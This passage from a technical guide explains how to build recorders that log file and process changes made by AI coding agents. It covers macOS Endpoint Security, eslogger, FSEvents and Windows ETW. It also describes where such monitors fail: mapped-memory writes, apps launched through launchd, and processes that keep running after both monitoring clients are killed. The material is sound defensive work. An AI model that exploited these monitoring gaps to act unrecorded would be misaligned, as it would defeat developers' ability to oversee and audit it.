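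An ES client can also work during testing and then fail after installation because it lacks permission. In *macOS 15 (Sequoia): Endpoint Security client runs by hand, but LaunchDaemon fails*, a developer describes a client that worked when started from a terminal but failed as a launch daemon on an unmanaged Mac, where the log showed that it lacked Full Disk Access. This is probably because macOS checks the responsible process, which is the terminal app when a program is started by hand. If the terminal app has Full Disk Access, the client can use it, but a launch daemon needs its own grant.

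Under the same rule, a developer who gives the terminal app Full Disk Access to run a recorder also gives it to everything else started from that app, including the coding agent, which can then read the developer's mail and messages. It's safer to run the recorder in one terminal app and the agent in another that doesn't have the permission. A second window of the same app isn't enough, because the permission applies to the whole app.

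### What macOS 27.3 changes

Apple is making Full Disk Access harder to grant, and one of its stated reasons is AI agents. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) quotes Apple's October 2 announcement, in which the company wrote that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed everything on a user's Mac without the user fully understanding it, and that the risks would "grow substantially" as agents become more capable and autonomous.

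The new controls arrived in the second beta (test version) of macOS 27.3 in November. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, quotes Apple's notice to developers and describes the new screens. To give a recorder Full Disk Access, a user of that beta has to:

1. Open the Full Disk Access list in System Settings, click the plus button and find the app on disk. Dragging the app into the list no longer works.
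2. Choose "Bypass System Protections" instead of the default button, "Choose Folders".
3. Click a red "OK" button separately for each type of data that the app could reach.
4. Click "Turn On Full Disk Access", which stays disabled until then.
5. Enter a password and confirm with "Modify Settings".

The default button gives the app access to selected folders, but a system-wide ES client needs Full Disk Access, so its call to `es_new_client` would presumably still fail with `ERR_NOT_PERMITTED`. An installer therefore has to include instructions to ignore the safer option and accept a series of warnings. Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, thinks the screens make the requesting app look like malware.

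But the warnings are accurate. Apple's support document, which Heer quotes, says that an app with Full Disk Access can read, change, delete and export a user's messages, emails and photos, as well as data from other accounts on the Mac, without asking. A fault in a recorder with this permission could do more damage than the agent it monitors.

Permissions that users have already granted stay in effect, so a recorder that has Full Disk Access before the update keeps it. Developers of backup apps, and of assistive technology that relies on the related accessibility settings, can request another entitlement that gives new users the same experience as before. Apple doesn't offer this to makers of ES clients, although System Settings now lists security software as a proper use of Full Disk Access. On Apple's forum, a security vendor asked why customers without MDM should face the extra steps for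 an app that already has the ES entitlement and can't work without the permission.

The third beta, in early December, added Private Folders. According to Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, it lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. Levytam (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*, reports that the prompts show how many emails or messages the app could reach. The feature may suit coding agents that need one protected folder, but it doesn't help a system-wide recorder, which receives events about files everywhere.

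An ES recorder can check whether it has Full Disk Access by trying to create a client and reading the error code. This is a small advantage over other apps that need the permission. In October, Tsai (2026) complained in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* that macOS gives apps no way to ask whether they have it. The recorder should make this check at every start and alert the developer if the call fails, because a recorder that lost its permission unnoticed after an update would record nothing.

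Tsai also objected that users can't see what an app with Full Disk Access has done. An ES client could provide much of that information, but the user would first have to grant it Full Disk Access too.

### Apple's eslogger tool

A developer can watch ES events without applying for the entitlement by using `eslogger`, which Apple has included with macOS since version 13. Apple signs the tool with its own entitlement. The user supplies the other two permissions by running it as root and giving Full Disk Access to the responsible process, usually the terminal app. A developer can start a basic recording like this:

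```sh
sudo eslogger fork exec exit create write close \
  truncate rename unlink clone > events.jsonl
```

`eslogger` writes each event as one line of JSON. It records events from the whole Mac, so someone still has to pick out those from the agent's process tree. An example in the manual, which a developer reproduced on Apple's forum, sends the output to `jq`, a JSON filtering tool. The filter keeps only programs started from the `zsh` shell and prints the shell's process ID with each program's path.

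According to Apple's manual, `eslogger` can subscribe only to NOTIFY events, so it can't hold a deletion while another program copies the file. It also doesn't offer everything in the ES interface. Apple warns developers not to build applications on it, because the structure of the output may change in any release without notice. A script that reads the JSON could misread it after an update, so anyone who keeps recordings should store the macOS version with them.

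According to its manual, `eslogger` also leaves out events from its own process group, a set of processes that a shell manages together. Otherwise, a program saving the output could cause new events, which would produce more output in a loop. A script that starts `eslogger` in the background and then starts the agent may put both in the same group, and the agent's changes will then be missing from the recording. Starting them from separate terminal windows avoids this, and using separate terminal apps also keeps Full Disk Access away from the agent.

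`eslogger` is the quickest way to find out what a coding agent does on a Mac, and it works well for a single investigation. It's a poor basis for a product because of Apple's warning about the format. Developers whose IT department keeps the administrator rights can't use it, since they can't run `sudo`.

### A virtual machine with System Integrity Protection off

Before Apple approves the ES entitlement, a developer can test a client in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs its own copy of macOS, with System Integrity Protection (SIP) turned off. SIP stops even root from changing protected parts of the system. With SIP off, macOS also no longer requires Apple's approval for the ES entitlement, so the developer can sign a test build locally with the entitlement included and run it. A system-wide client still has to run as root and needs Full Disk Access inside the virtual machine.

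Turning SIP off on the laptop would work too, but it would remove an important protection from a machine where an agent runs commands. A developer can delete a virtual machine after the test. Testing in a virtual machine can show that the recorder's code works, but it isn't a way to distribute the recorder. Results may also differ from those on a normal Mac, so a developer who posted test results for Ouroboros, a tool that runs developers' programs in a contained environment, described them as development evidence.

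A developer could also run the agent inside the virtual machine all the time and record everything there. That would give the recorder a clear boundary, much like a container on a Linux server, but the agent wouldn't be working on the developer's actual Mac.

### The client for a program's own descendants

macOS 27 adds `es_new_descendants_client`, which creates an ES client with a much smaller field of view. Apple's *es_new_descendants_client(_:_:)* defines what it sees:

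- For the process that creates the client, it receives NOTIFY events.
- For every descendant of that process, it receives both NOTIFY and AUTH events.
- All other processes are invisible to it.

The natural design for an agent recorder is a small program that creates the client, subscribes to events and then starts the agent. The agent, its shells and the tools they run become descendants of the recorder. This shortened C example shows the order of these steps. `save_event` stands for the recorder's own code.

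```c
es_client_t *client = NULL;
es_new_client_result_t result = es_new_descendants_client(&client,
    ^(es_client_t *c, const es_message_t *message) {
        save_event(message);
    });
if (result != ES_NEW_CLIENT_RESULT_SUCCESS) exit(1);

es_event_type_t events[] = {
    ES_EVENT_TYPE_NOTIFY_FORK,   ES_EVENT_TYPE_NOTIFY_EXEC,
    ES_EVENT_TYPE_NOTIFY_EXIT,   ES_EVENT_TYPE_NOTIFY_CREATE,
    ES_EVENT_TYPE_NOTIFY_CLOSE,  ES_EVENT_TYPE_NOTIFY_RENAME,
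    ES_EVENT_TYPE_NOTIFY_UNLINK
};
if (es_subscribe(client, events, 7) != ES_RETURN_SUCCESS) exit(1);

pid_t agent;
char *args[] = { "claude", NULL };
if (posix_spawnp(&agent, "claude", NULL, NULL, args, environ) != 0) exit(1);
waitpid(agent, NULL, 0);
```

The recorder subscribes before it starts the agent, so it can record the agent's first change. It can also identify the agent's process because it started that process. If the developer starts a second agent through another copy of the recorder, each client receives only its own agent's activity. The developer's editor doesn't appear in either record unless an agent starts it. A system-wide client would receive all of this activity together and have to separate it afterwards.

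The example ends when the agent exits, which is too early for real use because a development server that the agent started may keep running and changing files. A complete recorder would keep running until the remaining descendants had exited and it had emptied its queue. macOS 27 also adds `es_sync_client` for this.

The client also covers descendants that were already running when the process created it. Terminal apps and code editors are often ancestors of an agent that the developer starts by hand. An editor with the entitlement could therefore start recording in the middle of an agent session, although it couldn't recover earlier changes. A recorder that isn't an ancestor of the agent can't use this client to record it.

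A client can mute or unmute only processes inside its tree, and the call returns `ES_RETURN_ERROR` for any other process. Muting by the path of the program or the affected file works as it does for a system-wide client. A recorder will probably need to mute its own file events, since each write to its log can otherwise produce an event that causes another write. It should mute only those events, so that it still receives the fork event that shows it starting the agent.

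Apple adds that the client receives an event when a descendant submits or instigates it. Some ES events come from a system service acting on another program's request, such as the event for a program that registers to start automatically. If an agent's script makes that request, the client should receive the event even though a service outside the tree submits it. The client doesn't necessarily receive events for everything a service later does for the agent.

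### Why it needs neither root nor Full Disk Access

The descendants client still requires the ES entitlement, so a recorder's developer must submit the same application and may face the same wait. The client mainly benefits the recorder's users, who don't need an administrator password, a launch daemon or the series of warnings in macOS 27.3. A developer without administrator rights on a company laptop could run a signed recorder as an ordinary program, if company policy allows it.

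A second Apple engineer explained the reasons in the tutorial thread with two imaginary users, Alice and Bob, who share a Mac. A system-wide client must run as root because it crosses the boundaries between users, and it needs Full Disk Access because it can view operations on everyone's files. If Alice creates a descendants client, she sees only what her own program and its descendants do, not operations that Bob issues, so the client raises less privacy concern.

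The engineer made a similar argument about blocking operations. Alice can block only processes that she could already stop or suspend, and a critical system service will never be a descendant of her program. The argument is weaker when an agent runs a command through `sudo`, because the resulting process runs as root and Alice can't normally stop it. Apple describes the scope as the entire subtree and mentions no exception for such a process, but a recorder's developer should test whether the client covers it before relying on that.

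Apple developed the client with coding agents and similar programs in mind. The second engineer calls agents the "primary use case", because their behaviour is hard to predict and hidden instructions in the text they read can mislead them (prompt injection). Elliott adds that a sandbox with fixed rules is hard to build without holes when each agent needs different access, whereas a program with a descendants client can decide about each operation as it happens. Elliott also says that NOTIFY events let a developer monitor "basically 'everything'" that agents do through one interface. That is a fair description for most tools, but a descendants client, like any other ES client, misses changes made through mapped memory.

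Elliott expects developers to put the client mainly in helper tools or launch agents (background programs that `launchd` runs for a logged-in user, not AI agents), and advises against adding it to the middle of a large app, because developers have to be careful about which other parts of the system an ES client interacts with. The helper then has to start the coding agent itself, because an agent started by the main app would be the helper's sibling, which the helper's client can't monitor.

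### Longer deadlines for asking the user

The descendants client can also wait longer before answering an AUTH event. A program could use this time to pause a deletion by an agent and ask the developer whether to allow it. Normal deadlines are too short for that, since the developer may be busy or away from the desk.

An Apple security engineer describes the deadline settings in *New EndpointSecurity helper functions*. The function `es_set_deadline_min_milliseconds` sets a minimum deadline and works only with descendants clients. A system-wide client can shorten deadlines with `es_set_deadline_max_milliseconds` but cannot lengthen them, because a long wait could freeze a system service that the rest of the Mac depends on.

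If the developer still doesn't answer in time, the program can have macOS allow or deny the operation automatically. When the program later sends its own answer, it receives `ES_RESPOND_RESULT_ERR_DUPLICATE_RESPONSE`, which shows that macOS has already decided. The automatic decision applies only to that operation.

Longer deadlines could also help a recorder that holds each deletion until it has copied the file. With a descendants client, a slow copy delays only the agent's process tree. Apple's engineers suggest the longer deadlines for approval prompts and don't mention this use, but the same mechanism should support it.

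### What the descendants client cannot see

The process tree can leave out apps that a developer considers part of the agent's work. When a program asks macOS to open an app in the normal way, `launchd` starts the app, so it isn't a descendant of that program. The developer who began the tutorial thread had planned to monitor apps opened this way and realised that the client wouldn't see them. Elliott replied that a program can instead start an app directly through fork and exec. Apple doesn't encourage this, but Elliott says it basically works.

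The workaround helps a developer who controls how the app starts, but a coding agent chooses its own commands. If the agent uses the macOS command `open` to launch an app that then edits a project file, the client won't record the edit. It also won't record changes made by a background service that was already running when the agent gave it work. A system-wide client would record both kinds of change, but linking them to the agent would take further evidence.

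It's less clear whether a descendants client still covers a process after its parent exits. macOS then makes `launchd` the new parent, and programs sometimes cause this deliberately so they can keep running in the background. A developer asked about this case on Apple's forum in October 2026. Apple's definition includes descendants at every level but doesn't address the change of parent. A recorder's developer can test this by starting a script that detaches itself from its parent and then writes a file.

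Recording also stops if the recorder crashes or someone kills it, but the agent can keep running. In a post on Apple's forum, the Ouroboros developer described testing two descendants clients in a virtual machine with SIP off, so that one could take over if the other failed. The setup handled the loss of either client, but when the developer killed both, all the known processes kept running. In 200 trials of this setup, the developer also found that a surviving process could start a new command after both clients had gone, even though the clients were set to deny operations when they missed a deadline.

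A recorder that uses the descendants client may be unable to resume the record after a restart. The client covers existing descendants, but that doesn't obviously help, because the surviving processes descend from the old recorder process. A system-wide client is easier to recover, since `launchd` can restart it and it will again receive events from every process, though it will have missed those in between. With a descendants client, a separate program should watch the recorder, note the time if it disappears and warn the developer that the rest of the agent session has no record.

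### The routes compared

The entitlement column shows whether the person who builds or runs the recorder needs Apple's approval.

| Route | Entitlement from Apple | Root | Full Disk Access | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-wide client, distribution approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | All processes, on any user's Mac |
| System-wide client, development approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | All processes, on the developer's registered Macs |
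| `eslogger` | No, Apple's tool has its own | Yes | Yes, usually for the terminal app | All processes outside its own process group, NOTIFY events only |
| System-wide client in a virtual machine with SIP off | No | Yes | Yes | All processes inside the virtual machine |
| Descendants client, macOS 27 or later | Yes | No | No | The process that creates it (NOTIFY events only) and its descendants |

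## What FSEvents can and cannot say

A developer who can't get Apple's entitlement can still use FSEvents, because any program can subscribe to it. Dominic Giampaolo, one of its designers, explained in a 2007 talk for developers that it addresses two questions: whether anything has changed in a folder hierarchy, and whether anything is changing there now (Giampaolo and Knight, *Introduction to the FSEvents Framework*).

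### From the kernel to the subscriber

Apple's *Technology Overview*, a chapter of an archived programming guide, divides FSEvents into kernel code, a daemon and a database on disk. Apple published the guide in 2007 and last revised it in 2012, so it is better evidence of the design than of the current interface.

When a process changes a file, the kernel creates a raw event. Apple's kernel source file for these events, *vfs_fsevents.c*, shows that each one includes the type of change, the path, the time, the inode number and the ID of the process responsible. The kernel keeps the events in a pool that holds 4,096 by default. If a process repeats an edit to the same file within a second, with no other event in between, the kernel discards the repeat. It never discards creations, deletions, renames or clones in this way.

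The daemon, `fseventsd`, reads the raw events, merges many of them, saves the results in the history on the affected volume and passes them to subscribers. Neither the history nor the events sent to subscribers include the process ID from the raw events.

The kernel can lose events before the daemon reads them. When the pool is full, the kernel drops the new event and marks the stream of every program that reads raw events as incomplete. According to Giampaolo, making a process wait until there was room for its event could cause deadlocks, in which several programs wait for each other forever.

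### Creating a stream

A subscriber receives events through a stream. This shortened C example watches one project folder. `on_change` is the recorder's own function, which runs on `queue`.

```c
CFStringRef folder = CFSTR("/Users/ana/shop");
CFArrayRef paths = CFArrayCreate(NULL, (const void **)&folder, 1,
                                 &kCFTypeArrayCallBacks);

FSEventStreamRef stream = FSEventStreamCreate(
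    NULL, &on_change, NULL,
    paths,                          // folders to watch
    kFSEventStreamEventIdSinceNow,  // starting event ID
    0.5,                            // latency in seconds
    kFSEventStreamCreateFlagFileEvents |
    kFSEventStreamCreateFlagWatchRoot);

FSEventStreamSetDispatchQueue(stream, queue);
FSEventStreamStart(stream);
```

The first choice is which folders to watch. A stream covers everything below them, and a folder doesn't have to exist yet. Like ES, FSEvents resolves symbolic links, then matches paths as text. If a file has one hard link inside the project and another outside it, the project's stream doesn't report edits made through the outside link.

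The starting event ID determines whether the stream begins now or replays part of the history first. Event IDs always increase, even across restarts of the Mac.

Latency is how long the daemon waits before delivering events. By default, the first event after a quiet period starts a timer, and the subscriber receives everything that happens before the timer runs out as one group. With the `NoDefer` option, the subscriber receives the first event immediately and later ones as a group. With a longer latency, the daemon makes fewer deliveries but merges more events.

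The last argument holds the options. `WatchRoot` requests a notice if someone moves or renames the project folder itself. `FileEvents`, available since OS X 10.7, requests events about individual files. Without `FileEvents`, FSEvents reports only the folder in which something changed. In Giampaolo's demonstration, a script created about 5,000 files and the subscriber received a single event for their folder. That suited a backup program, which would scan the folder once, but it didn't show which files had changed.

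A program that receives folder-level events has to compare the folder with an earlier snapshot to find out what changed. Apple's *Using the File System Events API* suggests that the snapshot could be a list of filenames and modification dates. A recorder should take a snapshot even if it requests file-level events, because it will need one when events go missing. Giampaolo advises starting the stream before taking the snapshot. If the snapshot comes first, a change made between the two steps may be missing from both the snapshot and the stream.

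### Flags, and why they pile up

For each event, `on_change` receives a path, an event ID and a set of flags. The table shows the flags that matter most for a change record. Apple's header file, *FSEvents.h*, contains all of them except `ItemCloned`, a later addition that appears in the Docs.rs list for Rust programmers. Each flag's full name starts with `kFSEventStreamEventFlag`.

| Flag | What happened to the item at this path |
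|---|---|
| `ItemCreated` | A process created it |
| `ItemRemoved` | A process deleted it |
| `ItemRenamed` | It moved to or from this path |
| `ItemModified` | Its content changed |
| `ItemInodeMetaMod` | Its metadata changed, such as its permissions |
| `ItemXattrMod` | Its extended attributes changed |
| `ItemChangeOwner` | Its owner changed |
| `ItemCloned` | It is a clone, or a process cloned it |

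Other flags show whether the item is a file, folder or symbolic link. All these flags appear only on streams with the `FileEvents` option.

Several flags can appear on one event because FSEvents merges changes to the same item. Each flag is a single bit in a number, and merging switches on the bits for everything that happened. Suppose an agent runs a test script that uses a temporary file, and the recorder has set a latency of half a second:

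| Time | What the script does | Flag | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Creates `/Users/ana/shop/out.txt` | `ItemCreated` | `0x00000100` |
| 40 ms | Writes a line to it | `ItemModified` | `0x00001000` |
| 90 ms | Deletes it | `ItemRemoved` | `0x00000200` |

The recorder may then receive one event for `out.txt`, with the value `0x00011300`. This is the sum of the three flags and `0x00010000`, which marks the item as a file. The sum is the same whatever order the changes happened in, so it can't show which came first.

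The order matters because the same three flags could also result from the script deleting an `out.txt` that the developer wrote, then creating a new one and writing to it. In that case the developer's file is gone, whereas in the first sequence the project loses nothing of value. The event also doesn't show how many times the script wrote to the file or what the file contained.

If `out.txt` no longer exists when the recorder checks, the deletion probably came last, although another process may have made changes since. Another clue is a comment in the source code of watchdog, a Python library for monitoring files, that FSEvents merges events only for the same item at the same path. By that rule, deleting one `out.txt` and creating another should produce two events, because the new file is a different item. But Apple's header doesn't guarantee this, so a recorder should label any order it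 infers this way as a guess.

A shorter latency reduces merging but doesn't make the sequence reliable, especially for renames. FSEvents normally reports a rename as two events, one for each path, both flagged `ItemRenamed`. The subscriber has to match the pair, whereas Endpoint Security puts both paths in one message. In *how to solve broken event compression in fseventstream*, a developer swapped the names of two folders using a temporary name. When the renames followed each other quickly, the events didn't match what had happened. A pause of 50 milliseconds between steps restored the correct sequence, but an agent's script won't include such pauses.

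FSEvents can also omit an event from a chain of renames. ribram, in *osx fsevent api and tracking multiple rename events*, renamed several files in succession on OS X 10.8.2 and found no sign that file A had become file B. These tests are old, and later versions of macOS may behave differently. Palagashvili (2014), in *Using FSEvents API to receive events about individual files*, found that FSEvents, like ES, reports a move to the Trash only as a rename. A recorder that watches only the project folder can record that the file left, but not where it went.

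### Requests to rescan

Sometimes FSEvents can't identify the items that changed. It then sets the `MustScanSubDirs` flag, which means the subscriber must scan a folder and everything below it. In Apple's example, FSEvents may merge a change in `/Users/jsmith/Music` and another in `/Users/jsmith/Pictures` into one event for `/Users/jsmith`. The recorder then has to compare that whole folder with its snapshot.

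Two more flags can accompany the request and show where the problem arose:

- `KernelDropped` means that the kernel ran out of room for events. Giampaolo expected almost nobody to see this outside deliberate stress tests.
- `UserDropped` means that events got lost after leaving the kernel, which Giampaolo attributed to a client that was reading too slowly.

When either flag is set, the subscriber must scan every folder that the stream covers. The event's path may be just `/`, which does not show where the missing changes were.

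A scan can recover part of what the events would have shown. The recorder can list a file as deleted if it was in the snapshot but is now missing, and as altered if its hash has changed. It can't detect a file that was created and deleted between the snapshot and the scan.

Software can also misread a rescan request. *Chokidar does not handle kFSEventStreamEventFlagMustScanSubDirs properly, calls unlink callback* is a bug report about a JavaScript library that treated these requests as deletions. A commenter found that events for the individual files and folders followed anyway, and so chose to ignore the requests. That may be good enough for a tool that reloads a web page when its source changes, but in a change record it would hide the only sign that something was missing.

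A rescan request doesn't mean that anything changed, either. In *FSEvents vs Endpoint Security Framework for a macOS file-operation audit product*, the developer who wanted to audit media files reported frequent `MustScanSubDirs` events on external drives when nothing along the path had changed. The developer also got inconsistent flags from `cp`, Finder copies and saves in apps. Elliott saw this as the same inference problem that makes copies hard to record, but didn't explain the rescans on external drives. The disk format may be a factor. Giampaolo said in 2007 that FSEvents couldn't keep a permanent record on MS-DOS disks or detect whether another computer had modified them. A recorder that treated each rescan request as a change by the agent would add many false entries to its record.

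FSEvents may lose some events without warning. Watchexec's *macOS FSEvents limitations*, from the makers of a tool that reruns commands when files change, says that FSEvents can deliver events out of order and miss some entirely. Unlike gaps in Endpoint Security's sequence numbers, gaps in FSEvents' event IDs don't reveal lost events, because the IDs skip numbers in normal use. According to O'Reilly's *Advanced Mac OS X Programming*, one reason for the skipped IDs is that FSEvents may withhold events about another user's activity.

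### The missing process ID

The most serious limit for a change record is still the missing process ID. Without it, the agent's edits look the same as the developer's. No FSEvents option adds it, so FSEvents alone can't record what one agent session did.

Two FSEvents options let a subscriber separate its own process's changes from all others. `IgnoreSelf` leaves out the process's own changes, and `MarkSelf` labels them with the flag `OwnEvent`. An agent's maker could therefore subscribe from inside the agent and separate the agent's direct edits from everything else. But both options cover only the agent's own process, not the shells and tools it starts, so the files that `npm install` creates would look the same as the developer's own. Neither option works on replayed history.

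The kernel does have the process ID, and a program running as root can read the raw events from the device `/dev/fsevents`. Giampaolo told developers that they weren't supposed to read from it. The events share a common pool, so a program that reads too slowly can make Apple's own services lose events too. The source code also allows only eight readers at a time. The recorder would get only a process ID, without a start time or a program path, so a developer with root access will get a better record from `eslogger`.

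Timing can help a little in working out what made a change. If the developer was away from the desk while the agent ran, the agent probably made most of the changes in the project folder. But a sync program or an editor's background tasks could have made some of them, so the record should describe them as changes made during the session rather than changes made by the agent.

### What FSEvents can do without special permission

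A recorder can use FSEvents to watch an ordinary project folder without root or an Apple entitlement, so it works for developers whose IT department keeps the administrator rights. If the recorder isn't running as root, the FSEvents daemon checks that its user has permission to see the folder where each change occurred.

Giampaolo described that check in 2007, before macOS had its current privacy permissions. Those permissions protect Documents and the Desktop, where some developers keep projects. Anyone building a recorder should test whether it works in those folders without Full Disk Access.

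The other great strength is the history, which lets a recorder learn about changes that happened while it wasn't running. It works like this:

1. Before it stops, the recorder saves the last event ID it processed and the UUID of the volume's history, an identifier that changes if the history is no longer continuous.
2. When it starts again, it compares the saved UUID with the current one. If they differ, the old event ID is meaningless and the recorder has to scan the whole folder.
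3. If they match, it creates a stream with the saved event ID as the starting point.
4. The stream delivers the old events, then an event with the flag `HistoryDone`, then new events as they happen.

If a program saves event IDs, Apple recommends creating a single-volume stream with `FSEventStreamCreateRelativeToDevice`, because IDs from different volumes can conflict when someone connects a disk from another Mac.

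The history can help even if nobody planned to record anything. The friend whose Documents folder emptied on the day they first used Codex had no recorder running. A program could still have looked up the last FSEvents event ID before that afternoon and replayed everything after it. Those events might have included the paths of many of the missing files, but not the process that removed them. They would also have lacked exact times, because event IDs have no fixed relation to the clock. FSEvents finds the ID for a given time from the timestamps of its log files, so the match is approximate.

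How far back the history goes is uncertain. Giampaolo said that FSEvents kept everything indefinitely unless something went wrong or someone purged it, and that round-the-clock stress tests produced only three or four megabytes of logs a day. Only root can purge the history through the interface. A file named `no_log` in a volume's `.fseventsd` folder turns off logging for that volume. According to the pkg.go.dev documentation for a Go library that uses FSEvents, the history is advisory, so a program still needs to make full scans from time to time.

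FSEvents stores its history on the volume itself. Elliott points out that it can therefore reveal changes made to an external drive on another Mac, which ES on the first Mac could not have recorded. It doesn't reveal changes made to a drive under a different operating system, or changes another computer made to files on a network server.

### Checking an Endpoint Security record

FSEvents is most useful to an agent recorder as a check on Endpoint Security (ES), mainly because it detects the writes through mapped memory that ES misses.

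To make the comparison, a recorder starts an FSEvents stream with file-level events alongside its ES client before the agent starts. When the agent session ends, the recorder calls `FSEventStreamFlushSync`, which returns only after the recorder has received every event that occurred before the call. It should keep the stream open a little longer because the kernel may not yet have written changes in mapped memory to disk. Then it compares the paths from the two sources. This table assumes a system-wide ES client that records changes by all processes.

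| FSEvents | Endpoint Security | What the recorder can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the path | Reports a matching change | ES caught at least one change to this file |
| Reports the path | Reports nothing | The ES record has a gap |
| Reports nothing | Reports a change | Keep the ES event, since FSEvents may have missed or merged the change |
| Requests a rescan | Reports any number of changes | Compare the folder with the snapshot |

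The gap in the second row may come from a write through mapped memory, or the recorder may have muted the path, failed to subscribe to the right event type or lost ES events. FSEvents can't show which of these happened or which process was responsible. Listing the path in the change record as "altered, process unknown" is still better than leaving it out.

Some apparent gaps are only differences in paths. A stream for a single volume gives paths relative to the top of that volume, so the recorder has to convert them before comparing the two sources. If the agent renames a folder, the sources may also report a file inside it under different paths.

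Even in the first row's case, a change can go unnoticed. If a process saves `cache.db` with an ordinary write and later changes it through mapped memory, both sources report `cache.db`, so the comparison shows no discrepancy. A recorder can catch some of these cases by hashing the file after the last change that ES reported and again at the end of the agent session. If the hashes differ, the file changed in between.

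The check works less well with the descendants client in macOS 27. That client receives events only from the agent's process tree, so every file the developer saves appears in FSEvents but not in the ES record. The recorder can't distinguish these edits from changes the client missed. It could prompt the developer to leave the project alone while the agent works, or give the agent its own copy. Otherwise, it should list the unmatched paths separately and not attribute them to the agent.

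## How Event Tracing for Windows records files and processes

Event Tracing for Windows (ETW) can supply both the process starts and the file operations for a record of changes. Unlike FSEvents, it attaches a process ID to its events, and an administrator can turn it on without Microsoft's approval. But many of its file events identify the file by a number instead of a path, so the recorder has to work out the paths itself.

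Microsoft introduced ETW with Windows 2000, mainly for diagnosing faults and measuring performance. Microsoft's *ETW*, an overview for developers, advises against using ETW for control purposes because it doesn't guarantee that every event arrives. ETW also has no equivalent of Endpoint Security's AUTH events, so a program can't use it to pause a deletion.

### Providers, controllers, trace sessions and consumers

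Providers publish events to a trace session. The program that starts the trace session and chooses its providers is the controller, and the program that reads the events is the consumer. A recorder usually acts as both. If an agent's script writes to `server.js`, the event takes this route:

1. Before the agent starts, the recorder starts a trace session and enables the file provider for it.
2. The script's process writes to the file, and the provider, which is part of Windows, publishes a write event.
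3. ETW adds a header and copies the event into one of the trace session's buffers.
4. A separate writer thread empties the buffers into a file or passes their contents to the consumer.
5. The consumer decodes the event. ETW treats the content as plain binary data, so the consumer needs a description of the fields, such as the provider's manifest, an XML file.

Each event's header includes the time, the process ID and the thread ID, according to Park and Buch's *Improve Debugging And Performance Tuning With ETW* (2007). Each processor has its own buffers, so programs on different processors can log events without waiting for one another. The buffers can still overflow during a burst of activity such as `npm install`.

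The controller also chooses where the events go. If they go to a file, the recorder can process them all after the agent finishes. A real-time consumer receives them while the agent is running, so it can hash a file soon after a write. A trace session can also keep events in a fixed block of memory, where new events overwrite the oldest. A developer could leave such a trace session running and save its contents only after an agent had done damage, but the earliest events from a long agent session would be overwritten.

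According to Microsoft's *StartTraceA function (evntrace.h)*, a trace session stays active until a program stops it, the computer restarts, an I/O error occurs or the log file reaches its maximum size. If a recorder crashes while its session is logging to a file, Windows therefore keeps recording, whereas a macOS descendants client disappears with the process that created it. When the recorder restarts, it should clean up the old session before creating another.

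Microsoft also urges developers to avoid starting trace sessions on customers' machines. Most PCs can run only 64 sessions at once, and Windows uses some of them. A recorder that starts one session when the agent starts and stops it when the agent finishes follows this advice reasonably well.

### The older kernel logger and the newer providers

Windows has two sets of kernel events for files and processes, with different formats and different ways to turn them on.

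The older set of events comes from the NT Kernel Logger, which Microsoft's *NT Kernel Logger Trace Session* describes as a reserved trace session built into Windows. A controller uses flags to choose which types of event the session records. Tools that use the reserved session name can conflict, so Microsoft no longer recommends the NT Kernel Logger for new code. Current versions of Windows instead allow up to eight system loggers, which are trace sessions with permission to receive the same kernel events.

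The newer set of events comes from separate providers with manifests. Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-Process covers processes, threads and the program files they load, while Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-File covers file operations. Each provider can send events to up to eight trace sessions at once.

Neither set has complete documentation. Elastic's *Kernel ETW is the best ETW* (2024) counted 340 registered events of the older type, of which Microsoft had documented only 116. It found no official documentation for the newer kernel providers, but Windows stores their event descriptions on every PC, and the free program EtwExplorer can display them. These descriptions name the events and their fields but often don't specify exactly when Windows logs an event, so a recorder's developer has to test that.

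| | Older kernel logger | Newer providers |
|---|---|---|
| How a controller selects events | Flags for the whole trace session | Keywords for each provider |
| Documentation | Partial | Manifests only |
| Command line when a process starts | Yes | No |
| Event with a renamed file's new path | None in Microsoft's documented list | `RenamePath` |

The newer file provider is the better starting point for a change record because of its rename events. The older set is also worth using for processes because it records the command line.

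### Process starts and exits

Windows normally starts a program in one step, without the separate fork and exec of macOS, so a recorder needs only one event for each new process. The Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-Process provider logs this event as `ProcessStart` (event ID 1) and the exit as `ProcessStop` (event ID 2).

A controller selects these events with a keyword, a number in which each bit stands for a category. ired.team's *ETW*, a tutorial by a security researcher, uses `0x10` for process events and `0x40` for image events, which report when program files and libraries are loaded or unloaded. Their sum, the mask `0x50`, selects both. A change record needs only `0x10`, and including `0x40` can add dozens of library events for a single program.

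This shortened example shows PowerShell starting `node`. The values are invented, and the layout is simplified.

```json
{
  "provider": "Microsoft-Windows-Kernel-Process",
  "id": 1,
  "header": {
    "time": "2026-12-05T10:14:02.1184023Z",
    "ProcessID": 6320,
    "ThreadID": 7044
  },
  "data": {
    "ProcessID": 9184,
    "CreateTime": "2026-12-05T10:14:02.1181907Z",
    "ParentProcessID": 6320,
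    "ImageName": "\\Device\\HarddiskVolume3\\Program Files\\nodejs\\node.exe"
  }
}
```

The `ProcessID` field in the header identifies PowerShell, which was running when the kernel logged the event, while the `ProcessID` field in the data identifies the new `node` process. The recorder must read the field in the data for a process start and the one in the header for most file events.

The creation time distinguishes this process from a later one with the same ID. ETW can also add a `ProcessStartKey` to each event, which identifies the process that logged it. A recorder can then link a file event to the right process even if Windows has reused the process ID, much as it can with the audit token on macOS.

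The image name shows that `node` started but not what it is running. The tutorial includes a sample program by Windows internals author Pavel Yosifovich that uses the older kernel logger to print the parent ID and command line of every new process. A recorder that uses only the newer provider can try to read the command line from the running process, but a short-lived command may have ended by then.

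The sample's process table has two flaws. The sample lists the running processes before it starts the trace session, so it can miss a process that starts between the two steps. It also never removes processes that have ended, so when Windows reuses a process ID, adding the new process causes an error because the old entry is still there. A recorder should start the trace session before listing the processes and include the creation time in each table key.

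The Windows security log can also record process starts, under event ID 4688. Elastic considers those events easier to tamper with than `ProcessStart` because the kernel sends their data to a system service to publish, whereas it logs `ProcessStart` directly.

### Opening and creating are one request

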